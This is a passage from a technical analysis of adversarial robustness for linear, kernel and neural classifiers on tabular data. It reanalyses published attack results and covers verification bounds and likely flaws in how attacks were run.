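For the record (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), the two classifiers above have these losses:

| Budget | Logistic loss, weights (2, −1, 0.5) | Logistic loss, weights (1, 0, 0) | Hinge loss, weights (2, −1, 0.5) | Hinge loss, weights (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
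| ε = 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On this record, the first classifier has the lower loss under ordinary training, but the second has the lower loss under training against an attack budget of 0.2, because its smaller weights limit how much the attack can change its score.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles ℓ1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the total loss. A regularisation penalty applies however well the model fits the data, but in the worst-case hinge loss the term is inside the maximum, so it has no effect on a record's loss once y·s(x) exceeds 1 + ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same observation about logistic regression, where the term's effect fades gradually as the model becomes more confident.

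There is a case in which the two are exactly the same. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, compare two ways of training a linear SVM. One minimises the hinge losses of the m training records plus a penalty:

c‖w‖ + max(0, 1 − y₁s(t₁)) + … + max(0, 1 − yₘs(tₘ)).

A support vector machine can be trained by minimizing the sum of its losses plus a penalty of c times the norm of its weights. It can also be trained without the penalty, by minimizing the largest total loss an adversary can cause by altering the training records, where the sizes of all the alterations sum to no more than c. The two methods have the same solutions if no flat boundary separates the training records and the norm on the weights is the dual of the norm that measures the alterations. The usual ℓ2 penalty therefore corresponds to ℓ2 alterations, and an ℓ1 penalty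 to ℓ∞ alterations.

Changing record i by δᵢ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖‖δᵢ‖, so a total budget of c can raise the sum by at most c‖w‖. The adversary can reach this maximum when the classes overlap, because at least one record then lies on the wrong side of the boundary, where the hinge loss rises linearly with distance. Using the whole budget to move that record directly away from the boundary adds exactly c‖w‖.

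This equivalence gives less protection than it appears to. The adversary in the theorem has one budget for the whole training set, whereas every applicant who lies to a bank can alter a whole record. The standard SVM minimises ½‖w‖₂² plus the sum of the hinge losses, and calculus shows that the matching c is the length of the learned weight vector. In the example, this length, and therefore the total budget, is 2.29. Split evenly across the 614 training records in Diabetes, that is about 0.004 per record. Xu and colleagues regard a separate budget for every record as too pessimistic for their purpose, which was to explain why regularised classifiers cope well with noise and new data. However, it is the right assumption for an attack on a deployed model.

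The exact result also requires the classes to overlap. If a flat boundary separates the training records, the penalty is only an upper bound on the harm the adversary can do. For logistic regression, it is only an upper bound even when the classes overlap, because the slope of the logistic loss never reaches 1.

Feature scaling also affects the protection. A standard penalty protects against changes of the same size in every direction. Xu and colleagues point out that rescaling the features to equal variance amounts to assuming larger disturbances in the features that vary more. An SVM trained on standardised glucose and age thus guards against changes measured in standard deviations, which may not be the changes likely to occur in a patient's record.

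### Kernel SVMs

A kernel SVM is a linear SVM in another space. The kernel corresponds to a map Φ that sends each record to a point with very many coordinates, and K(t, x) is the dot product of Φ(t) and Φ(x). The boundary is flat in that space but curved in the original one. Xu and colleagues extend their theorem to this setting, but with an adversary that alters Φ(x) rather than x. With the Gaussian kernel, K(t, x) = exp(−γ‖t − x‖²), distinct training records are always separable after the mapping, so the penalty is again only an upper bound on the harm.

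Something useful still carries over to the original records. Under the Gaussian kernel, the squared distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x + δ) is 2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖₂²), which is never more than 2γ‖δ‖₂². The score can therefore change by at most √(2γ)·‖w‖·‖δ‖₂, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector in the new space, and the minimal ℓ2 perturbation is at least

|s(x)| / (√(2γ)·‖w‖).

The number γ controls the kernel's width. When γ is small, the kernel is wide and even distant training records influence the score. When γ is very small, K(t, x) is close to 1 − γ‖t − x‖². The ‖x‖² term cancels when the SVM adds up its training records, because training requires the sum of the αᵢyᵢ to be zero. The remaining score is linear in x, so the boundary is almost flat. When γ is large, each training record affects only its immediate surroundings. The score becomes a set of separate bumps, and the boundary can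 wrap tightly around single records.

A narrow kernel also leaves an attack with little to follow. Suppose a table has one feature and two training records, one at 0 with class −1 and one at 1 with class +1. With equal weights and no offset, the score is

s(x) = exp(−γ(x − 1)²) − exp(−γx²),

and the boundary is at x = 0.5 for every γ. At x = 1 the true minimal perturbation is thus always 0.5. The lower bound above gives 0.40 for γ = 1 but only 0.10 for γ = 25.

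A test record at x = 2 belongs to class +1, and the boundary lies 1.5 to its left. But for γ = 1, the score at x = 2 decreases to the right, away from the training records, so FGSM with a budget of 1.6 moves the record to 3.6, where the score is 0.001 and still positive. Moving it to 0.4 would have reversed the decision. FGSM moves the record the wrong way because the score approaches zero far from all the training records without becoming negative.

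With γ = 25, the slope at x = 2 is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so they can still take a step unless the computer rounds the slope to zero. DeepFool divides the score by the slope, so its first step would be more than 100 million units long if the SVM has an offset of 0.1.

Tables with many features make this more likely, because squared distances add up over the features. Two randomly chosen records with 30 standardised features have an average squared distance of about 60. With γ = 1, the kernel value at that distance is around 10⁻²⁶. Scikit-learn's default would set γ to 1/30 here, which gives a kernel value of 0.14.

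A kernel SVM may appear robust because its gradients mislead the attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found kernel models harder to attack than neural networks in most of their tests. They also describe two earlier studies with differing results. Wang found that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. Han and Rubinstein attacked Gaussian SVMs by gradient descent and found that carefully making the kernel less smooth increased robustness substantially. This narrower kernel could have moved the boundary away from the records or flattened the gradients that the attack relied on, and success rates alone are not enough to tell which happened.

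The usual check for gradient masking is an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients. Yadav and colleagues include one called SPSA, which estimates the slope from the model's outputs at points near the record. This can reveal a gradient hidden by rounding or a flat loss. SPSA would not help in the one-feature example with γ = 1, where the slope is accurate but leads away from the boundary.

### Multilayer perceptrons

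An MLP with ReLU units is piecewise linear. Within each piece, no unit switches on or off, and the network is a single linear function whose weight vector is the gradient of the score. The distance formula for linear classifiers therefore holds only within the piece that contains the input.

A network with one feature and two hidden units is enough to show what can go wrong:

s(x) = 0.4 + 0.2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.6).

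At x = 0.5 the second unit is off, the score is 0.5 and its slope is 0.2. The linear formula wrongly places the boundary 2.5 to the left, because the first unit switches off at x = 0 and the score stays at 0.4 for all x below 0. To the right, the second unit switches on at x = 0.6, the slope becomes −2.8, and the score reaches zero at x = 0.786. The minimal perturbation is therefore 0.286 to the right, opposite to the direction given by the gradient at x = 0.5.

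FGSM moves left and fails at every budget. PGD with a budget of 0.3 starts at a random point between 0.2 and 0.8 and succeeds if the start lies above 0.6, which happens a third of the time. With five random starts, it succeeds about 87% of the time. If PGD succeeds here, the minimal perturbation is at most 0.3, but a failure does not prove that it is larger, so the attack gives only an upper bound.

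A lower bound must take account of every piece that the attack could reach. The Lipschitz constant of a score is the smallest number L for which

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

holds for all pairs of records. Since the score cannot change faster than this, the minimal perturbation is at least |s(x)|/L. For a linear classifier, L is the dual norm of the weights and the bound is exact. For the small network, L is the steepest slope, 2.8, and the bound is 0.5/2.8 = 0.179.

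Finding L exactly is hard for larger networks, but an upper bound is easy to compute. ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so L is at most the product of the layers' largest stretching factors. In the example, these factors are 1.41 and 3.01, which gives an upper bound of 4.25 on L and a lower bound of 0.118 on the perturbation. The product is usually larger than L, because the two can be equal only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Each extra layer adds another pair of directions that may not match.

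### Formal verification

Formal verification aims to prove that no alteration within the budget changes a model's decision on a given record. Given enough time, an exact method always determines whether such an alteration exists. An approximate method can prove some records robust, but when it finds no proof, the record may be vulnerable or the method may be too imprecise.

For ReLU networks, the exact approach turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. A unit with input z and output h gets a variable a that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If z can only lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities describe the unit:

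h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), h ≤ u·a.

The constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. The solver searches for the lowest score within the budget. In the worst case, the work doubles with every unit that could be either on or off, which is why, as Scholten notes, such methods scale poorly to large models.

An MLP is easier to analyse when the table has few features. Each of the 64 units in the first hidden layer of Scholten's MLP switches on or off at a hyperplane in feature space. With five features, 64 hyperplanes divide the space into at most about 8.3 million regions, so at most that many of the 2⁶⁴ conceivable on–off patterns can occur. Within a small perturbation budget around one record, most units cannot switch.

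Interval arithmetic is a cheaper, approximate method. It starts with the range of values that each feature may take and calculates the range of every later quantity. For a budget of 0.27 in the example network, x lies between 0.23 and 0.77. The first hidden unit then lies between 0.23 and 0.77, and the second between 0 and 0.17. The lowest score these ranges allow is 0.4 + 0.046 − 0.51 = −0.064, so the proof fails. In truth the score cannot fall below 0.044. The calculation combines the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second, although both depend on the same x and cannot occur together. The methods applied to this one record give:

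| Method | Minimal perturbation at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Product of the layers' stretching factors | at least 0.118 |
| Steepest slope | at least 0.179 |
| Interval arithmetic | at least 0.25 |
| Exact calculation | 0.286 |
| PGD with budget 0.3, if it succeeds | at most 0.3 |
| FGSM | no information |

In a linear score each feature appears only once, so this problem cannot arise. Ranzato and Zanella prove that interval arithmetic is exact for linear SVMs with two classes. For nonlinear kernels they add a second method, which represents every intermediate result as a linear expression in the changes to the features, plus one term for all approximation errors. Their example is an SVM with two features, a quadratic kernel and four support vectors, the training records that determine its boundary. Each feature may change by up to 1. Interval arithmetic alone places the score between −9.2 and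 12.7, so the decision could be either class. The linear expressions narrow that range to between 0.2 and 3.1, where every score is positive and the decision cannot change.

Ranzato and Zanella built these methods into a tool called SAVer and tested it on the MNIST digits. They compared its results with published results for neural networks from a similar tool, DeepPoly. The table gives the share of images that each tool proved robust under an ℓ∞ budget, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

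| Budget | SVM, Gaussian kernel | SVM, polynomial kernel of degree 9 | Network with adversarial training | Network with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

These results show that the Gaussian SVM was robust on all the tested images at a budget of 0.03. DeepPoly could not prove that the standard network was robust on 90% of them, but the network may still have been robust on some of those images. Ranzato and Zanella also had to read the network percentages off published charts. The largest budget in the table is a tenth of the 0.3 that He and colleagues use on tabular data.

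The same experiments also tested images that the SVM misclassified. SAVer could prove that the SVM's answer stayed the same throughout the permitted range much less often for these images than for correctly classified ones, so errors tended to lie closer to the boundary. If this also holds for tabular data, an attack that aims only to reverse the model's decision will often need only a very small change to turn an error into a correct answer. This is another reason to exclude misclassified records when calculating an average distance.

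*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023) obtains tighter proofs by rewriting the SVM as a neural network. With a linear or polynomial kernel, the network has one hidden layer with a unit for every support vector. With a Gaussian kernel, it has two hidden layers. The first squares the difference between the record and each support vector, feature by feature, and the second adds up the squares and applies the exponential. The method replaces the equations that connect the layers with weighted penalties for violating them, then minimizes the score plus the penalties. Whatever the weights, this minimum is never higher than the true lowest score. The method adjusts the weights to raise the minimum, and if it ends above zero, the record is robust.

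On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, Liu and colleagues proved the same share of images robust as SAVer did for SVMs with linear kernels, and a larger share for SVMs with nonlinear kernels. Some of the images that SAVer had left undecided were therefore robust. Written as a small network, the kernel SVM also looks more like the MLP, though its first layer uses training records in place of freely learned weights.

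Both studies used only images, and their percentages do not apply to tables with eight features and much larger budgets. Work on fairness is closer to the tabular case. A classifier is individually fair if it treats similar people alike, such as two applicants who differ only in sex. Proving this for one person is the same kind of problem as proving robustness, with a different set of permitted changes. In *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines*, Pal, Ranzato and colleagues verify individual fairness this way for SVMs with linear, polynomial and Gaussian kernels, and produce a pair of records as a counterexample when verification fails.

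Proving a property for every possible record is much harder than proving it for the area around one record. According to *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, earlier methods that sought such global guarantees for neural networks could handle only a few dozen hidden neurons. Scholten's MLP, which has 96, would be too large for them. Robust accuracy requires only a local proof for each test record.

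### What to expect from an experiment

If two linear classifiers share the same data, scaling and accuracy, a large difference in an ℓ∞ attack's success rate against them must come from their weights and offsets. Anyone with access to the models can check this by comparing each record's distance to the decision boundary, |s(x)|/‖w‖₁. If the distances are similar but the success rates differ, the cause is the attack, likely because of the flat part of the hinge loss.

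No comparable result ranks the MLP or the kernel SVM against the linear models. An MLP can reproduce any linear score, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The most robust MLP is therefore at least as robust as the most robust linear classifier, but ordinary training minimises the loss on unaltered records and does not necessarily find that network. Yadav and colleagues leave to future work a mathematical explanation of how far the boundaries of kernel machines and neural networks lie from individual records.

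It is also unclear whether a larger network is more robust. Yadav and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Hassani and Javanmard of networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay fixed at random values. It found that having more hidden units than the data require makes these networks less accurate under attack. But in most of their own experiments with such networks, Yadav and colleagues found that robustness rose with the number of hidden units.

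FGSM can measure a linear classifier's robustness exactly, whereas an attack on an MLP or a kernel SVM can overstate the model's robustness but not understate it. So if an experiment finds an MLP less robust than logistic regression on the same records, a stronger attack could only widen the gap, but it might reverse the opposite result.

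## The direct comparison on five datasets

He and colleagues ran the same five attacks on logistic regression, a linear SVM and an MLP, using the same test records for all three. They mainly wanted to find out which attacks make the least noticeable changes. They did not rank the classifiers by robustness, but readers can easily do so from their tables, which list a success rate and several distances for each classifier.

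### Setup and success rates

The attacks used records from the 20% of each dataset held out for testing. The MLP had hidden layers of 24, 12, 12 and 12 ReLU units and a softmax output. The paper mentions five ReLU layers but lists only these four widths. FGSM and PGD had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and the other three attacks had none. LowProFool ran only on Diabetes and Breast Cancer, the two datasets without categorical features.

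He and colleagues describe a grid search over the attacks' settings and report the best values it found. For FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, these values, including the budget of 0.3, match the defaults in the documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the package they used. They acknowledge that choosing a suitable budget for tabular data is difficult and that an exhaustive search for each dataset would be impractical.

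The table shows the share of attacked records that each classifier got wrong after the attack, next to its clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | LowProFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 85.26% | 84.95% | 84.95% | 69.86% | 82.69% | – |
| Adult | Linear SVM | 85.35% | 84.75% | 84.75% | 14.76% | 85.32% | – |
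| Adult | MLP | 85.23% | 84.65% | 85.15% | 45.19% | 84.51% | – |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 80.50% | 80.73% | 80.73% | 72.40% | 81.25% | – |
| German Credit | Linear SVM | 80.50% | 80.73% | 80.73% | 18.23% | 81.25% | – |
| German Credit | MLP | 79.00% | 76.56% | 78.65% | 61.98% | 80.73% | – |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 79.56% | 79.26% | 79.26% | 69.46% | 79.33% | – |
| COMPAS | Linear SVM | 79.97% | 79.76% | 79.76% | 20.81% | 79.76% | – |
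| COMPAS | MLP | 81.08% | 80.82% | 80.89% | 72.09% | 80.47% | – |
| Diabetes | Logistic regression | 76.62% | 75.00% | 75.00% | 75.00% | 78.13% | 75.78% |
| Diabetes | Linear SVM | 76.62% | 75.78% | 75.78% | 25.78% | 75.78% | 75.78% |
| Diabetes | MLP | 75.32% | 72.66% | 72.66% | 71.88% | 72.66% | 72.66% |
| Breast Cancer | Logistic regression | 98.25% | 96.88% | 96.88% | 90.63% | 98.44% | 98.44% |
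| Breast Cancer | Linear SVM | 97.37% | 98.44% | 98.44% | 4.69% | 98.44% | 98.44% |
| Breast Cancer | MLP | 97.37% | 96.88% | 96.88% | 82.81% | 96.88% | 96.88% |

FGSM and PGD have identical rates on both linear classifiers for every dataset, as expected for a linear score. On the MLP, PGD does better on three datasets, by at most two percentage points. He et al. conclude that DeepFool is the most effective attack overall and that Carlini and Wagner's attack is the least effective.

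The percentages also indicate how many records the attacks used. The 4.69% rate for Breast Cancer corresponds to 3 of 64 patients, and no whole number of the 114 patients in the test set gives that rate. Every rate in the table fits a total equal to the largest multiple of 64 within the test set: 64 for Breast Cancer, 128 for Diabetes, 192 for German Credit, 1,408 for COMPAS and 6,464 for Adult. He and colleagues mention 1,408 adversarial examples in one COMPAS experiment. The attacks probably ran in batches of 64 and skipped the last, incomplete batch, though the paper doesn't say so. For Breast Cancer, that would leave out 50 of the 114 patients.

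### Why the success rates follow the clean accuracies

The FGSM and PGD rates are all within 2.7 percentage points of the classifier's clean accuracy. Under He and colleagues' way of counting, an attack that reverses every decision, right or wrong, has a rate exactly equal to the clean accuracy. The rates therefore probably reflect clean accuracy rather than robustness.

Whether an attack reverses a model's errors depends on which label the attack uses. If it uses the true class, misclassified records stay misclassified, and an attack strong enough to defeat the model completely scores 100%. If it uses the model's own prediction, it pushes misclassified records towards the correct class. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses the model's predictions for FGSM unless the user supplies true labels. He et al. do not state which labels they used.

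The published figures are consistent with FGSM reversing the prediction for every attacked record in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and classifier, and with PGD doing so in 13. On COMPAS, for example, logistic regression misclassifies 295 of the 1,443 test records before the attack and correctly classifies 292 of the 1,408 attacked records after FGSM. If FGSM reversed every prediction, these 292 are original errors and the other three are among the 35 records left out. The remaining combinations depart only slightly from complete reversal. On Adult, at least 13 of the 6,464 attacked records must have kept their original prediction under logistic regression.

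The rates could have been the same with true labels only if, for every combination, the number of records still classified correctly after the attack happened to be close to the model's original number of errors. It is far more likely that the rates were calculated with predicted labels and that the attack reversed nearly all predictions. He and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but if it is right, robust accuracy at this budget was close to zero for all three classifiers.

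The attack success rates therefore cannot rank the classifiers. Suppose two models are both 80% accurate, but reversing any decision takes an ℓ∞ change of 0.02 for the first and 0.25 for the second. With a budget of 0.3, attacks on both would have a success rate of 80%, although the second model needs changes more than twelve times as large. Where the real rates differ, the differences are mostly due to accuracy or chance. On Breast Cancer, FGSM has a success rate of 98.44% against the linear SVM and 96.88% against logistic regression, a difference of one patient.

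The distances suggest that a useful budget would have been well below 0.3. When DeepFool attacked the linear SVM, its changes to the records had an average ℓ∞ size of 0.11 on Adult, 0.14 on Breast Cancer, 0.16 on Diabetes and 0.18 on COMPAS. The average reached 0.30 only on German Credit. Since DeepFool minimises ℓ2 distance, the smallest ℓ∞ changes could be even smaller.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack on the linear SVM

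The classifiers differ most under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has a success rate of 45% to 91% on logistic regression and the MLP, but only 5% to 26% on the linear SVM. Taken at face value, these rates would make the SVM by far the most robust of the three.

The next table converts the SVM's percentages into numbers of records.

| Dataset | Errors without an attack | Records attacked | Errors after Carlini–Wagner | Errors after DeepFool | Average ℓ2, Carlini–Wagner | Average ℓ2, DeepFool |
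|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 954 of 6,513 | 6,464 | 954 | 5,515 | 0.0006 | 0.1108 |
| German Credit | 39 of 200 | 192 | 35 | 156 | 0.0001 | 0.4128 |
| COMPAS | 289 of 1,443 | 1,408 | 293 | 1,123 | 0.0017 | 0.2360 |
| Diabetes | 36 of 154 | 128 | 33 | 97 | 0.0091 | 0.2305 |
| Breast Cancer | 3 of 114 | 64 | 3 | 63 | 0.0018 | 0.3923 |

The SVM makes about as many errors after the attack as without it, and the alterations are almost zero. The low success rates therefore mostly reflect the SVM's ordinary errors. COMPAS is the only dataset on which the attack must have caused new errors, at least four. If Carlini and Wagner's attack changed no decisions and DeepFool reversed all of them, the two error counts would add up to the number of records attacked. The actual sums differ from that number by one to eight records.

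He and colleagues excluded this combination from their distance analysis because its success rate was below 30%. They suggest that the attack failed because the linear SVM uses the hinge loss, which is not differentiable in the way that the losses of the other two models are.

Their results make this explanation doubtful. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss, so they should have been affected most by a problem with the hinge loss, but they reversed nearly all of the SVM's decisions. Carlini and Wagner's attack does not require the training loss. Snyk Labs' *Adversarial inputs to image classifiers* describes its adversarial loss as a comparison of the classes' logits, and for a linear SVM the corresponding score has the same gradient everywhere. The SVM also may not have used the ordinary hinge loss. SimpleML, a library that wraps scikit-learn's models, lists the squared hinge loss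 as the default for this classifier, and that loss is differentiable everywhere, unlike the ordinary hinge loss. He and colleagues do not mention changing the default.

A more likely cause is the form in which the attack received the SVM's predictions. The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox indicates that its general wrapper for scikit-learn models gets predictions from either `predict` or `predict_proba`. Scikit-learn's linear SVM has only `predict`, which returns a class label. If the toolbox passed on that label, the attack would have received an output of 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the other, however close the record was to the boundary.

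Carlini and Wagner's attack cannot move gradually towards the boundary when the model outputs labels instead of scores. It minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c·z, where z should fall as the record approaches the boundary. With labels, z stays at 1 until the record crosses. The toolbox's version uses a line search, which tries steps of different lengths and looks for one that lowers the objective. A step from the original record that stops short of the boundary increases ‖δ‖₂² and leaves z unchanged, so it raises the objective. Increasing c doesn't help, because c·z is the same before and after the step. The attack can succeed only if a trial step happens to cross the boundary, which is most likely for records already very close to it.

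This would explain the tiny alterations and the few new errors. FGSM and PGD would not have the same problem, because they need only the direction of the gradient. The explanation is an inference from the documentation and the published results, and He and colleagues do not consider it. Running the attack on the SVM's continuous score would show whether it is correct.

### DeepFool's long steps on logistic regression

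The average ℓ2 distances also show a large difference between the two linear models.

| Dataset | DeepFool, logistic regression | DeepFool, linear SVM | DeepFool, MLP | Carlini–Wagner, logistic regression | Carlini–Wagner, MLP | FGSM, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| German Credit | 0.64 | 0.41 | 1.13 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| COMPAS | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
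| Diabetes | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Breast Cancer | 1.70 | 0.39 | 1.54 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 1.53 |

On Breast Cancer, DeepFool's alterations are more than four times as long for logistic regression as for the linear SVM. DeepFool may have missed the shortest path to logistic regression's boundary, rather than the boundary being much further from the records. It should find the shortest ℓ2 path to a flat boundary in one step, but its alterations average 1.70, compared with 1.53 for FGSM, which does not try to minimise ℓ2 distance, and 0.44 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack failed on a few records, but far too few to explain the difference.

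Two patients from the Diabetes dataset illustrate the excess. Logistic regression correctly classified both as not having diabetes, and both attacks reversed the decision.

| | Glucose | Insulin | BMI | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 19, original | 86.0 | 71.0 | 30.2 | 24.0 |
| Patient 19, Carlini–Wagner | 136.0 | 69.3 | 43.2 | 24.3 |
| Patient 19, DeepFool | 159.5 | 51.3 | 49.0 | 32.7 |
| Patient 57, original | 74.0 | 45.0 | 29.7 | 23.0 |
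| Patient 57, Carlini–Wagner | 136.9 | 43.8 | 46.0 | 23.2 |
| Patient 57, DeepFool | 191.9 | 13.4 | 59.9 | 36.9 |

DeepFool moved all of these features, as well as blood pressure and skin thickness, in the same direction as Carlini and Wagner's attack, but further. Since the smaller changes from Carlini and Wagner's attack had already reversed the decision, DeepFool must have gone well past the boundary, unless the two features missing from the published example had a strong opposite effect.

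DeepFool would overshoot like this if it worked with logistic regression's probability instead of its score. The score is a straight line along the path to the boundary, but the probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) levels off as it approaches 1. Its slope with respect to the score is P(1 − P). To reach P = 0.5, DeepFool divides the remaining difference by this slope, so it tries to lower the score by

(P − 0.5) / (P(1 − P)) = (eˢ − e^(−s)) / 2.

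The correct step lowers the score by s. For a score of 3, the probability is 0.953, which is 0.453 above 0.5, and the slope is 0.045. DeepFool therefore lowers the score by about 10, which is 3.3 times the necessary amount. The record ends with a score of about −7 unless clipping stops it earlier.

| Score | Probability of the predicted class | Change DeepFool attempts | Times too long |
|---|---|---|---|
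| 1 | 73.1% | 1.18 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 3.63 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 10.02 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 27.29 | 6.8 |

DeepFool stops as soon as the decision changes, so it can't correct the mistake. The attack still counts as a success, and the mistake shows up only in the distance.

The documentation supports this explanation but does not prove it. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators.classification.scikitlearn* page, the general wrapper's use_logits option is off by default. For logistic regression, predict_proba returns probabilities. The toolbox's description of DeepFool does not specify whether the attack expects logits or probabilities. THU-ML's *Source code for ares.attack.deepfool* describes a version of the attack that avoids the problem by computing gradients of the logits. He and colleagues do not discuss the overshoot, and if they switched the toolbox to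 logits, the overshoot must have another cause.

However, the distances fit the probability explanation. DeepFool should overshoot most when a model is confident, and models are usually more confident on easy datasets. DeepFool's average distance is 3.9 times that of Carlini and Wagner's attack on Breast Cancer, where logistic regression is 98% accurate, and 1.4 times on Diabetes, where it is 77% accurate. Patient 57 started with lower glucose than patient 19 and about the same BMI, so the model was probably more confident that patient 57 was healthy. DeepFool's changes also exceeded the other attack's by more for patient 57.

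The linear SVM produces no probabilities that could level off in this way. If the toolbox gave DeepFool class labels, the attack would have moved toward the boundary in equal steps and overshot it by at most one step. The SVM's distances may therefore also be slightly too long, but not by a factor that grows with confidence.

### Altered attributes and impossible records

He and colleagues also checked whether the attacks changed attributes an attacker should not be able to alter, such as race and sex. FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack never changed them. DeepFool did, but only on logistic regression and the MLP. The table shows how many of the 6,513 records the study lists for Adult were altered.

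| DeepFool on Adult | Race | Sex | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 17 | 16 | 472 |
| Linear SVM | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP | 648 | 345 | 1,096 |

On COMPAS, DeepFool changed race in 8 records for logistic regression. For the MLP, it changed race in 16 records and sex in 36. The published table for German Credit repeats these numbers exactly, although it covers different attributes and a test set of only 200 records. This is probably a copying error, so the German Credit counts are best ignored.

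The counts are weak evidence that the MLP depends heavily on race and the SVM ignores it. He and colleagues explain the changes to race on COMPAS by the weights of logistic regression, which give race considerable influence on its predictions and sex little. The length of DeepFool's steps probably matters too. To change a category in one-hot encoding, an attack must move two columns by a combined total of more than 1. On Adult, the largest change DeepFool made to any feature averaged 0.42 for logistic regression and the MLP, but only 0.11 for the linear SVM. With steps that short, DeepFool would rarely reach another category however much weight the SVM gave to race. Comparing the models' weights, or measuring how often changing race alone alters a prediction, would better test how much each model depends on race.

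Long steps also produce strange records. In one COMPAS example, DeepFool changed an 80-year-old man with no prior offences into an 18-year-old with 38, and his race from Caucasian to Native American, but his age category stayed at "Greater than 45". In a second example, an 83-year-old also became 18 with 38 prior offences, and the age category changed to match. He et al. consider the match a coincidence, because DeepFool has no rule that connects the two features.

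LowProFool changed the two diabetes patients' data even more than DeepFool did. It raised glucose to 199 and BMI to 67.1 for both, and lowered patient 57's insulin to 2.65, far below the reference range of 16 to 166 that He and colleagues give. Carlini and Wagner's attack reversed the same decisions with smaller changes, so some of these extreme values are due to the attacks rather than the classifier. But even that attack raised patient 19's BMI by 13 points, from moderate to severe obesity.

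### Distances for the MLP

Whether the MLP appears more robust than the linear models depends on the attack. DeepFool needed longer alterations for the MLP than for logistic regression on every dataset except Breast Cancer, which suggests that the MLP is more robust. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed shorter alterations for the MLP on Adult, German Credit and Breast Cancer, which suggests the opposite. LowProFool's average ℓ2 distance on Breast Cancer was 1.71 for the MLP, 1.30 for logistic regression and 0.95 for the SVM. On Diabetes, it was shortest for the MLP, at 0.60, compared with 0.75 and 0.66 for the linear models.

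DeepFool probably overshot on the MLP for the same reason as on logistic regression. According to the toolbox's release notes, as republished by the security service Safety CLI, the toolbox takes predictions and gradients for TensorFlow models directly from the model's output. In this study, that output was softmax probabilities. On Adult and German Credit, changes of category lengthen the distances further, because each one moves a record by 1.41.

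On Adult, Carlini and Wagner's attack left the MLP wrong on only 45% of the records, while PGD left it wrong on 85%. If Carlini and Wagner's attack was equally likely to fail on correct and incorrect predictions, it reversed about 43% of the MLP's decisions and 78% of logistic regression's. He et al. average the distances over all attacked records, including the failures, and failed attempts may have left many records almost unchanged. The MLP's short average distance of 0.19 could therefore come from the attack's frequent failures.

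The way He and colleagues count success also affects their main conclusion, that attacks face a trade-off between effectiveness and being hard to notice. They found that successful alterations by the three attacks without a budget tended to be larger than unsuccessful ones. But their definition counts an attack as unsuccessful if it turns an original error into a correct answer. For DeepFool on the linear SVM, 285 COMPAS records count as unsuccessful, close to the model's 289 original errors. If errors lie closer to the boundary than correct predictions, as Ranzato and Zanella's results on images suggest, smaller alterations can reverse them. The difference in size would then reflect where the errors lie rather than a trade-off.

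To measure how unusual the alterations were, He and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which treats a change as larger if it goes against the correlations in the data. The three classifiers had nearly equal values on four of the datasets. On Breast Cancer, however, FGSM's average was 0.71 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the linear SVM and 0.28 for the MLP, although its ℓ2 distances were similar, at 1.53, 1.50 and 1.42. The attack on logistic regression may have produced more unusual records because a linear model can give weights of opposite sign to two features that normally rise and fall together, such as radius and perimeter. FGSM then raises one and lowers the other, a combination that hardly occurs in real tumours.

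These values are useful only for comparison with each other. A Mahalanobis distance is always at least as large as the largest change to any single feature, measured in standard deviations. FGSM moved the Breast Cancer features by about two standard deviations on average, so the formula that He and colleagues print could not have produced distances below 1.

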